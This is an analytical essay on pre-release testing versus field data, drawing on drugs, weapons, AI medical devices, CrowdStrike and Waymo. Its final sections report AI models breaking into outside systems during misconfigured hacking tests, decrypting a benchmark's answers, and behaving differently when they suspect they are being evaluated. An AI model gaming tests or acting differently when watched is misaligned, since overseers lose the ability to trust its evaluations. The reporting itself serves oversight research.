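Merck sold Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, from 1999 until 2004. Philipson and his colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to it. They took that number from the FDA's database of voluntary reports, which misses most cases. A recalculation published in 2024 used epidemiological data instead. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues had compared members of a large California health plan who took Vioxx with members who took similar painkillers, and had scaled the difference up to all American prescriptions. They estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks, 44 percent of them fatal. The lower figure gives

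88,000 × 0.44 = 38,720 deaths

38,720 × 16.2 = 627,264 life-years lost,

where 16.2 is the number of years that Philipson and his colleagues themselves assumed each victim lost. One drug would then have cost about twice as many life-years as the law gained on the most generous estimate. With the higher figure the loss is 997,920 life-years. In money, the harm from Vioxx comes to between $32 billion and $232 billion, depending on the value of a life-year and on how heavily one discounts future years. Subtracting even the largest gain, $31 billion, leaves a net loss of $1–201 billion.

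Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that the estimated deaths were "not real deaths" but the product of a model and a series of assumptions. Gieringer's estimates of how many people died waiting for slow approvals rest on bolder assumptions, and nobody can name those people either. A better objection is that the members of one health plan may not represent the whole country. If the true number of deaths were half the lower estimate, the loss would be about 314,000 life-years, roughly equal to the law's largest estimated gain.

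The other problem is that the recalculation attributes all of the harm to the law, although the FDA might have approved Vioxx without it. The table shows what share of the harm a slower review would have had to prevent for the law to have done more harm than good. It leaves out the other withdrawn drugs and any benefit from Vioxx.

| Life-years lost to Vioxx | If the law gained 140,000 life-years | If the law gained 310,000 life-years |
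|---|---|---|
| 627,264 | 22% | 49% |
| 997,920 | 14% | 31% |

Merck applied for approval of Vioxx in November 1998 and received it six months later. In the early 1990s a review commonly took about two years, and at that pace the decision would have come in late 2000. By then a large trial had found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on an older painkiller. That result probably wouldn't have stopped the approval, since the FDA knew of it in 2000 and left Vioxx on the market, adding a warning to the label in 2002. A slower review would more likely have delayed the drug by about 18 months. If Merck had still withdrawn Vioxx in September 2004, its time on sale would have been a little over a quarter shorter.

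A quarter is within the range in the table, so the recalculation doesn't establish that the law did net harm. But it does show that Philipson and his colleagues' upper bound was too low. The number of withdrawn drugs is also a poor measure of safety. Companies withdrew nine during the study period, and on these figures one of them did enough damage to put the whole gain in doubt.

### Approvals just before a deadline

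Vioxx was one of several drugs the FDA approved close to its deadline that later caused serious trouble. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, looked for a general pattern. They first showed that the deadlines changed the FDA's timing. The approval rate for priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. This peak did not exist before the law.

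They then followed 337 drugs after approval. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise because few drugs were withdrawn.

The comparison group included drugs approved after a missed deadline, which one would expect to be the most difficult of all. This counts against the explanation that drugs approved just before a deadline are riskier only because reviewers finish the easy ones early and leave the difficult ones until last. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens at the end of a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In 2003, FDA staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish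 labels. Drugs approved under the deadlines were also less likely to have gone before an advisory committee.

The data have been bitterly disputed. Carpenter's earlier version, published in 2008, found severe safety problems in 14 percent of 97 drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent of 216 others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. After the FDA pointed out mistakes, Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said "a whole bunch" were missing from the FDA's own records. His corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few could change the result substantially.

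Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 article contains clear errors and omits obvious confounding variables. Once they corrected for both, they report, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had been accused of hurrying, but the objection may still be right. With so few safety problems to count, though, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance.

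*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) offers some support for Carpenter from a different kind of deadline. It found that about 20 percent of drug approvals come in December, compared with about 8 percent if they were spread evenly. Regulators seem to hurry to finish pending reviews before the holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more adverse effects, including deaths, even after controlling for the disease, the size of the market and priority status. Officials could still be leaving difficult cases until the end of the year for reasons these variables don't capture.

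Both lines of research are about rushed review of the evidence. The companies had run the same trials they would have run anyway. If rushed review does cause harm, the FDA could reduce it by hiring more reviewers or letting a few deadlines slip, without requiring trials to enroll more patients.

### Cancer drugs approved on early signs

Accelerated approval lets the FDA decide with less evidence, since the company can run the confirmatory trial afterwards. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They counted the patients in Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, who received the drugs for these uses before the evidence was complete. They then used survival results from trials to estimate how much longer these patients lived than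 they would have on the standard treatment.

About 179,000 patients got early access and gained about 76,000 life-years, an average of five months each, which is a lot for people with advanced cancer. But the gains were uneven, and 55 percent of the patients received drugs that hadn't been shown to lengthen life. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain, and the other 87 produced the remaining 24,000 life-years.

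About 30,000 patients, or 17 percent, took a drug for a use that was later withdrawn. They had the side effects and perhaps gave up a better treatment, and the total of 76,000 life-years doesn't appear to account for these harms. It also leaves out a possible benefit, since a drug that doesn't lengthen life may still relieve symptoms.

Early access cost Medicare an additional $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year. The cost per life-year was about $26,000 for melanoma, which is low for cancer treatment, and $4.5 million for breast cancer.

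Accelerated approval depends on later trials to confirm a drug's benefit, and these often come late. Companies had not completed them for nearly half of the accelerated approvals granted between 1992 and 2020, according to research that Naci and colleagues cite. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports that a use can stay on a drug's label for a long time after a trial has failed to confirm any benefit. Many confirmatory trials also measure tumors again instead of survival. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials, of which 34 showed a significant improvement in survival. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement.

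One finding in the same study supports critics of accelerated approval. Drugs that improved survival took a median of 2.15 years to go from accelerated to full approval, while the others took 3.70 years, because big effects show up sooner. If the FDA had required survival data from the start, patients would probably have waited less time for the three drugs that did most of the good than for the drugs that did little. But they would still have waited longer for those three than they did, and many people with advanced lung cancer live less than two years.

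The program has probably saved many years of life, but most patients received a drug that didn't help them live longer, at great expense. Nobody knew in advance which patients those would be.

### Weapons built before the tests were finished

The Pentagon has often bought weapons in quantity before finishing the tests, a practice called "concurrency". POGO's 2002 report *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* collects cases from the decades before the Pentagon test office existed or had much influence.

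| Weapon | What the military did before testing was complete | What tests or use revealed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-5 cargo plane | Had 40 built, with wing parts for 20 more | A defective wing | Repairs to all 77 aircraft, and new wings in the 1980s |
| Bradley fighting vehicle | Approved full-rate production in 1979, six years before live-fire tests | High vulnerability to anti-armor weapons | Changes to about 3,200 vehicles still to be built, and refits of many others |
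| Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun | Ordered 146 in 1982 and 1983 | The gun could not reliably find or hit its targets | Cancellation in 1985, after more than $1 billion |
| B-1B bomber | Began operational testing three years after the decision to produce it | The systems for jamming enemy radar and for warning of threats jammed each other | Upgrades estimated at more than $11 billion |

POGO chose these cases to make an argument, and not all the upgrade money went to fixing faults that an earlier test would have caught. A missing test was also not always the problem, since the Army learned in 1982 that the Sergeant York's radar was unreliable and ordered the guns anyway.

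In 1988 the Air Force supported an initial batch of 40 C-17 cargo planes. The Secretary of Defense cut it to ten because operational testing had not started, so there were fewer aircraft to repair when the tests found problems. A compromise like this keeps the production line running while limiting how many planes are built before the design is tested.

#### Missile defense

On January 2, 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exempted missile defense from many of the normal rules. A weapon usually has to meet written military requirements before it goes to operational testing. Rumsfeld dropped those requirements in favor of building whatever capability was available and improving it. Christie, who then ran the Pentagon test office, had to negotiate for test data piece by piece. He told Congress that parts of the system were still too immature for his office even to plan operational tests.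 The administration wanted a basic system in Alaska by 2004. POGO summarized the prevailing view as a belief that any missile defense, however limited, was better than none.

The Pentagon met that date. It put the first interceptors into silos in July 2004, before the version it was deploying had hit a target in a test. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor did not launch. The deployed design first intercepted a target in September 2006.

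The Missile Defense Agency began installing interceptors with a new "kill vehicle", the part that separates from the rocket and collides with the warhead, before that part had flown in an intercept test. Both tests in 2010 failed, and the second exposed a flaw in the guidance system. The new kill vehicle didn't hit a target until June 2014. GAO reported that year that the cost of demonstrating and fixing it had grown from $236 million to nearly $2 billion. The agency also had to repair interceptors it had already installed.

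The gain is much harder to measure. The United States had a missile defense in place when North Korea tested a long-range missile in 2006, and an enemy can't be sure that an unreliable defense will miss. The system has hit its target in little more than half of its tests, and it has never faced a real attack.

The exemption alone doesn't explain the result. THAAD was also exempt from the formal milestones, but its managers kept testing, and it did much better. After its early failures, they redesigned the missile and flew it repeatedly before handing it to the Army.

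#### The F-35

The Pentagon started producing the F-35 fighter long before testing was finished, though it skipped no major test. The first test aircraft flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon signed the first production contract in 2007. Planners believed computer models had become good enough that flight tests would mostly confirm the design.

They were wrong about that. Tests found cracks in the structure, trouble with the pilot's helmet display, and a tailhook that failed to catch the wire that stops aircraft on a carrier's deck. In June 2014 an engine caught fire before takeoff, and the military temporarily grounded the fleet. Each discovery required changes to the design and then to the aircraft already built. GAO reported in 2013 that the program expected to spend $1.7 billion reworking aircraft from the first ten production batches. Frank Kendall, who calls the test office "burdensome",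 described the decision to start production so early as "acquisition malpractice" in 2012, when he was the Pentagon's acting chief weapons buyer.

The $1.7 billion is a small percentage of what those aircraft cost, though it does not account for the aircraft that pilots could use only for training because their software was unfinished. Building early let the Marine Corps declare its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015. The Pentagon did not finish operational testing until 2023 or approve full-rate production until March 2024, by which time the factory had delivered about 1,000 aircraft. Waiting for that approval before building in quantity would have left the services with old fighters for most of a decade. But starting production a few years later than 2007 would have avoided much of the rework and sacrificed little capability, because the early aircraft couldn't do much.

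### Two cases for speed

Roadside bombs in Iraq were killing American troops in Humvees, the military's standard light trucks, whose flat undersides catch the blast. Mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles, or MRAPs, sit high off the ground and have a V-shaped hull that deflects it. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them the Pentagon's top buying priority in May 2007. The Pentagon ordered from several manufacturers at once and tested the vehicles during production, so thousands were on order before anyone knew how reliable they were. It eventually bought about 27,000 for more than $45 billion.

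The Pentagon postponed tests of reliability and handling, but it still tested early on whether the vehicles would protect their crews in a blast. Engineers set off explosives under sample vehicles, and the results helped decide which designs to buy in bulk. South Africa had used V-shaped hulls since the 1970s, so the technology also wasn't new.

Most of the problems found later involved handling. The vehicles were heavy, with a high center of gravity, and some rolled over. Many were poorly suited to Afghanistan's mountain tracks, so the Pentagon ordered a lighter model for that terrain in 2009. Using several manufacturers also meant having several sets of spare parts and training courses.

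Gates later wrote that troops in MRAPs had casualty rates about 75 percent lower than those in Humvees. Using military records from Iraq, the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with armored Humvees had saved lives in infantry units at a reasonable cost, but that replacing armored Humvees with MRAPs did not appreciably reduce deaths any further. The Pentagon disputed this. The two claims may be partly compatible, since an MRAP can protect its passengers very well in an explosion while its unit loses people in other ways, for example on foot. Still, the benefit of rapid fielding's best-known success is less certain than people usually assume.

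It is also a poor example of testing causing delay. Marines in Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 such vehicles in February 2005, and the Pentagon's inspector general later found that the Marine Corps had failed to act on it. The two-year delay happened because officials thought armored Humvees were good enough, so waiving tests would not have shortened it.

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, volunteers sent commercial drones to the Ukrainian front without formal acceptance, and the government shortened the process for military models. Russian jamming can make a drone useless within weeks. Operators report which radio frequencies have stopped working, and workshops change the radios, antennas or software before sending out the next batch. A year-long test program would have certified drones against jammers the Russians had already replaced. American drones, some of which had passed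 Pentagon vetting, did badly at first because their makers had not designed them for such heavy jamming.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated in 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Even so, they estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view attack drones, which a pilot steers through a video link, failed to reach their target. That failure rate would be intolerable in an interceptor or a fighter, but is tolerable in a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and carries nobody. The crew that launches the drone still takes a risk for nothing when it fails.

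We can't tell how many of those failures more testing would have prevented. Enemy action causes many of them, but some come from faulty parts and bad assembly, which a workshop could catch with a short check before shipping. Ukraine's experience supports skipping long formal trials, but it provides little evidence about whether to skip the short check.

### AI medical devices

Most AI medical devices reach American patients through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The route doesn't require a trial that follows patients. The FDA has cleared 1,357 AI devices, 78 percent of them for radiology. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that only three were tested for their effect on patients' health. Some manufacturers run a clinical study anyway, so devices that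 had one can be compared with devices that didn't.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records as of November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled, many more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. Forty-three percent of the recalls came in the first year after clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

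Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty. Running the software on old patient records counted as validation, even without a trial.

A recall may mean only that the manufacturer corrects the device on site, and the study did not count injuries. Nearly 97 percent of the devices were not recalled in their first year. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers, though the researchers had taken them from the FDA's public database.

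Another of the study's results shows how hard recalls are to interpret. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pushing these companies to launch too soon. But large companies also tend to have more machines in more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault and prompt a recall.

A second group got a weaker result. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had been recalled. Of the devices without a clinical study, 7.8 percent had been recalled, against 2.6 percent of those with one. But recall rates also differed by type of device, at 12.1 percent for software built into a machine and 2.1 percent for software alone. After the researchers adjusted for this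 and other differences, the estimated chance that a typical device would be recalled within a year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one. Both estimates were so uncertain that their ranges overlapped almost completely.

The truth may lie between the two studies. Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users reported after release. If a missing study lets a software fault through, and the fault leads to a recall, adjusting for the fault removes part of the effect they were looking for.

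A clinical study doesn't guarantee that a device will avoid recall. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which covers the same 903 devices, reports that 13 of the 43 recalled ones had a published clinical study, and that only four of those 13 gave details of its design. The kind of study also matters, because the most common reports among the recalled devices were of problems with use, such as staff not working with the software as the manufacturer had expected. Running the software on stored scans can't reveal these problems, however many scans there are. Finding them requires testing with ordinary radiologists on an ordinary shift, the equivalent of operational testing in the military.

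### Why none of these is a clean experiment

In nearly all of these cases, the damage depended on how many units were in use when someone found the fault. Millions of people had taken Vioxx. The Missile Defense Agency had to fix interceptors already in their silos, and the F-35 program had to rework aircraft it had already paid for. Ukrainian workshops only had to change the next batch of drones.

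These cases don't show what would have happened with more testing, because nobody chose at random which products would go out early. The FDA gives accelerated approval to drugs for patients with few alternatives, so these drugs differ from the rest before anyone takes them. Gates hurried the MRAPs because soldiers were dying, and the same urgency brought him money and attention that an ordinary program never gets. If a rushed product does well, the money may have helped more than the rush.

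Usually several things changed at once. The user-fee law gave the FDA both deadlines and more reviewers, and the deadlines may have made reviews worse while the extra reviewers made them better. Rumsfeld's order changed the requirements, the contracts and the testers' access on the same day.

The harms of lighter testing are also easier to document than the gains. A withdrawn drug, a failed interception and a recalled scanner all leave records, but no record identifies the soldier who survived because a vehicle came a year early. Researchers therefore have to estimate the gains with a model, which can be wrong by as much as the whole effect, as the two estimates for Vioxx show. Writers on both sides also remember the cases that suit them. A fair sample would include the many products that went out early and were adequate, but nobody has collected those.

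## Whether data from use can replace tests

Advocates of iterating on field data expect to find a product's faults before many people are exposed to them. They are right about some faults, which data from use can reveal within an hour, but others stay hidden for years, however many people use the product.

### From a failure to a fix

Suppose the veterans' claims website miscalculates benefits for people with two disabilities that the agency rated in different years. Correcting this error from field data takes six steps. A veteran with two such ratings has to file a claim (exposure), and the site has to get the amount wrong (failure). Somebody has to notice and tell the agency (report). A developer has to trace the complaint to the calculation (diagnosis), write a correct version (fix) and put it on the live site (delivery).

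Faults that appear only under unusual conditions take the longest to find through use. A flaw in a warship's missile defenses can go unnoticed through 20 years of peace. Failures may also be hard to see when they happen. Everyone notices when a website crashes, but a veteran may not notice an underpayment, because the letter gives a plausible figure and the veteran has nothing to compare it with.

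People who do notice a problem may not report it. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators and later admitted that the report was false.

Automatic logs don't depend on anyone's honesty, but somebody still has to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its AI models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during hacking tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts, so the company didn't discover the fourth case, from January 2026, until seven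 months later, in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

A reported problem can still be misdiagnosed. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, which covers fiscal 2015, describes cabin-pressure trouble on F/A-18 fighters during tests of a missile-protection system. People thought the problem was isolated until later tests found it on three jets. Fixes can fail too. A crane for launching boats from one of the Navy's coastal warships kept breaking down after the program office and the manufacturer had worked on it, and the crew couldn't repair it without the manufacturer's help.

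Fixes are easy to deliver to a website but hard to deliver to an interceptor in a silo. Correcting a drug's label does not help patients who have already had the side effect.

### What a clean record proves

If a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

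(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So

p ≈ 3/n.

This "rule of three" gives the same limit of about 8 percent for the Army's bridge-laying vehicle after 36 rounds without a failure. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, as many as 1,000 could have liver failure, even if the trials were run correctly.

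Critics of long trials are therefore right that no affordable trial will detect the rarest harms, but the same rule applies after release. The first 3,000 customers provide no more evidence than 3,000 trial patients did, and usually less, because nobody examines the customers on a schedule.

The rule also works only if past uses resemble future ones and someone would have noticed any failure. If a drone has flown 10,000 times without crashing, but never near a Russian jammer, the rule can't predict how it will do near one.

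### Strange harms and ordinary ones

Most products can't have a clean record, because bad things happen to their users anyway. People have heart attacks whether or not they take a new pill. To find out whether the pill causes more of them, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who don't take it. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

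where p₁ is the rate without the pill and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual standard of statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent "power", meaning that it would detect a real difference four times out of five.

If the pill doubles a risk from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the formula gives about 23,500 people in each group. By then about 47 people on the pill will have had the event, compared with 23 or 24 in the other group, so the pill will have harmed about 23 people.

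The number changes enormously with the background rate. Each of the three products below harms one user in 1,000.

| What the product does | Background rate | Users needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Causes a harm that people almost never suffer otherwise | About zero | 3,000, for a 95% chance of at least one case |
| Doubles an uncommon risk | 1 in 1,000 | 23,500, plus as many people for comparison |
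| Raises a common risk by a tenth | 1 in 100 | 163,000, plus as many people for comparison |

A single strange case makes doctors ask questions, even though it doesn't prove that the product caused it. Thalidomide's limb defects were so unusual that doctors in West Germany and Australia traced them to the drug without a large study, though this still took about four years from the start of sales in West Germany. Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common among older people anyway, so a doctor with one such patient had little reason to suspect the painkiller.

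The same applies to software. If an AI system that screens benefit claims starts deleting files, the agency will know within hours. If the system instead raises the share of claims wrongly refused from 1.0 to 1.1 percent, it may do more harm, but no single applicant or clerk will be able to tell.

### Reports that never arrive

These calculations assume that every harm gets counted. Drug regulators rely heavily on passive reporting, in which doctors, patients and companies report harms they suspect a drug caused. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared such reports with more careful counts. In the median study, 94 percent of adverse reactions went unreported, and half of the studies fell between 82 and 98 percent. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85 percent.

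If 94 percent of reactions go unreported, each report represents about 17 people who had the reaction. If a regulator waits for three reports before it investigates, about 50 people will have had the reaction by then.

Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is often fatal, causes large areas of skin to come away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and its monitoring program received reports of only 4 percent of them, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. But the same article describes an Australian hospital where nearly 72 percent of patients with severe skin reactions had reports, so low rates aren't inevitable. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had found under-reporting was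 strongly related to what health professionals know and think about reporting, so training might help.

The fraction of cases that go unreported varies, so regulators can't correct for it by simply multiplying the number of reports by 17. Doctors report more about new drugs than old ones, and a news story can prompt many reports about a drug that has not become more dangerous. Reports also come without a comparison group. If a regulator receives 200 reports of heart attacks among users of a drug, it can't tell from them how many people took the drug or how many of those people would have had heart attacks anyway.

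Health plan records, like those behind the higher estimate of Vioxx deaths, are a better model for learning from use because they cover patients whether or not anyone suspects a drug, and they include people who don't take it. Software can do better still if it reports crashes automatically, but it can't report wrong answers automatically unless the developer has some way of knowing the right ones.

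### Releasing in stages

Staged release is the usual way to limit the damage. Suppose a product harms one new user in 1,000 on their first day of use. The company recognizes the problem after five reported failures, then needs ten days to check the reports and stop the release. Assume for now that people report every failure.

| New users per day | Time until the fifth failure | People harmed by then | People harmed during the next ten days |
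|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About an hour | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 days | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 days | 5 | 1 |

The third column doesn't change. If the company needs k failures to recognize a fault, k people get hurt however slowly it releases the product. Staging reduces only the harm done while the company processes the reports. In symbols, the expected number of people harmed is

k + p × m × d,

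where m is the number of new users a day and d is the number of days between the last necessary failure and the halt. Staging lowers m. If people report only 6 percent of failures, the first term rises from 5 to about 83, and staging can't lower that either. Better reporting can.

In this example, reducing the number of users from 100,000 a day to 1,000 prevents 990 injuries. Reducing it further to 100 prevents nine more, but the fault takes another 45 days to appear, and most of the people who would benefit from the product have to wait during that time.

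A company can get k below one if it can detect a fault before the fault hurts anybody. Self-driving car companies put a human in the driver's seat at first, so that many of the car's mistakes end with the driver taking over, but this is another form of testing.

A staged release can miss faults that are rare or slow to cause harm. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 people has about a 90 percent chance of including no one affected. If the harm takes two years to appear, a company that widens the release every month will have reached everybody before the first case.

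### The update that went to everyone

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that businesses install on their computers to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent Windows machines running Falcon a routine update meant to gather data on possible new methods of attack (CrowdStrike, 2024). It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

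CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of update defined 21 input fields, but the code that used it supplied fewer (20, according to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*). Earlier updates of the same type had worked because their 21st field was a "wildcard", which accepts anything, so the program never needed the missing value. The July update was the first to require it, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed.

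CrowdStrike had been sending out such updates since March, and it trusted the new one partly because the earlier ones had caused no problems. But none of the earlier updates had used the missing field, so the number of relevant trials, the n in the rule of three, was zero.

The company already released new versions of the main program in stages, but it sent this kind of update to everyone at once because attackers move fast and customers want protection immediately. That is a respectable reason, because an update that takes days to reach a hospital could leave it exposed to an attack. But this fault crashed computers as soon as they loaded the file. An hour-long first stage of 1,000 machines would have caught it, and so would loading the file on one ordinary Windows computer before release.

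The fix was also hard to deliver. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little over an hour, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. By July 29, ten days after the update, about 99 percent of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

After a failed update, CrowdStrike promised more thorough tests and extra validation checks before release, along with a staggered release that would start with a small "canary" group.

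### Learning from miles driven

Self-driving cars once seemed the hardest case for field data. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published *Driving to Safety*, which asked how far such cars would have to drive to prove that they were safe. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

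without a death to show that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show that the cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths than people, with 80 percent power, they would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and would need other methods as well.

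Waymo, Google's sister company, had covered 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported about 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries, and about 90 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than human drivers would have had in the same places.

Both results can be right. RAND's 11 billion miles is the distance needed to detect a 20 percent reduction in deaths, which are very rare. Injuries are about 70 times as common, and an 80 percent reduction is much easier to detect than a 20 percent one. On RAND's figures, about ten million miles would be enough to detect an 80 percent reduction in injuries. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have caused only one or two deaths in 127 million miles, so Waymo's record over that distance was not enough on its own to compare its cars with human drivers on fatal crashes.

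The comparison comes from Waymo, but it relies largely on crashes that companies must report to the federal government. Outsiders could reasonably dispute the exact percentages, because matching human drivers to the same streets and conditions takes judgment and people fail to report many minor crashes. But an error large enough to erase an 80 percent difference seems unlikely.

Waymo's record is probably the best example of field data settling a question that tests couldn't. But the company collected that data only after years of testing in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a safety driver, and it then opened one city at a time. Each software update also makes the older data slightly less relevant, because it came from cars running different code.

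A good average can also hide a particular fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times since the start of the school year. Several of these incidents came after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. Nobody was hurt, so the incidents did not appear in the injury figures. The district found the fault because its buses carry cameras and a car passing a bus with its stop sign out is unusually easy to recognize as a failure.

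### Faults that appear only in use

The case for learning from use is strongest for faults that depend on how real people behave. Of the 75 operational tests DOT&E counted in fiscal 2015, 29 found significant problems that nobody had known about. One problem was in a system that protects Marine Corps helicopters from heat-seeking missiles. The manual correctly gave the time for each step of restarting the system after a fault, but only a realistic mission revealed that the steps together could leave a crew at risk for an extended time.

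These were tests, however. The helicopter crew found the problem by using the equipment as they would in combat, which they could do without a war. If users' behavior exposes a fault, governments can often get the same information from a realistic test with typical users, before thousands of other people have the product.

DOT&E also found that programs had known about most of the problems before operational testing began, including 75 percent of those that affected how well a weapon did its job. Many programs had planned to deal with them later. This weakens the argument that field data would speed up repairs, because these programs already had data on the problems and hadn't fixed them.

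Some faults can be found only after release. A test can't reproduce ten years of use by a million patients, or an enemy who studies a weapon and changes tactics. Testers also can't anticipate every use that millions of people will find for a chatbot, as OpenAI learned from the misuse of its early models.

### AI models that recognize tests

AI adds another reason to distrust tests, because a model can recognize when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how, during a test of finding obscure information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized the test and decrypted its answers. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them at nearly the American level. The UK AI Security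 Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. In one of its tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it may be in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when a line in the instructions announced a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on one task, and the writer calls it very tentative.

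OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was for changed the results significantly, while telling it only that it was in a test did not. A wrong explanation of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. The two findings may be consistent, since the line in the LessWrong experiment also told the model what the benchmark measured.

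Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers of the results can't tell whether to trust the model more or less.

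### Replacing tests or adding monitoring

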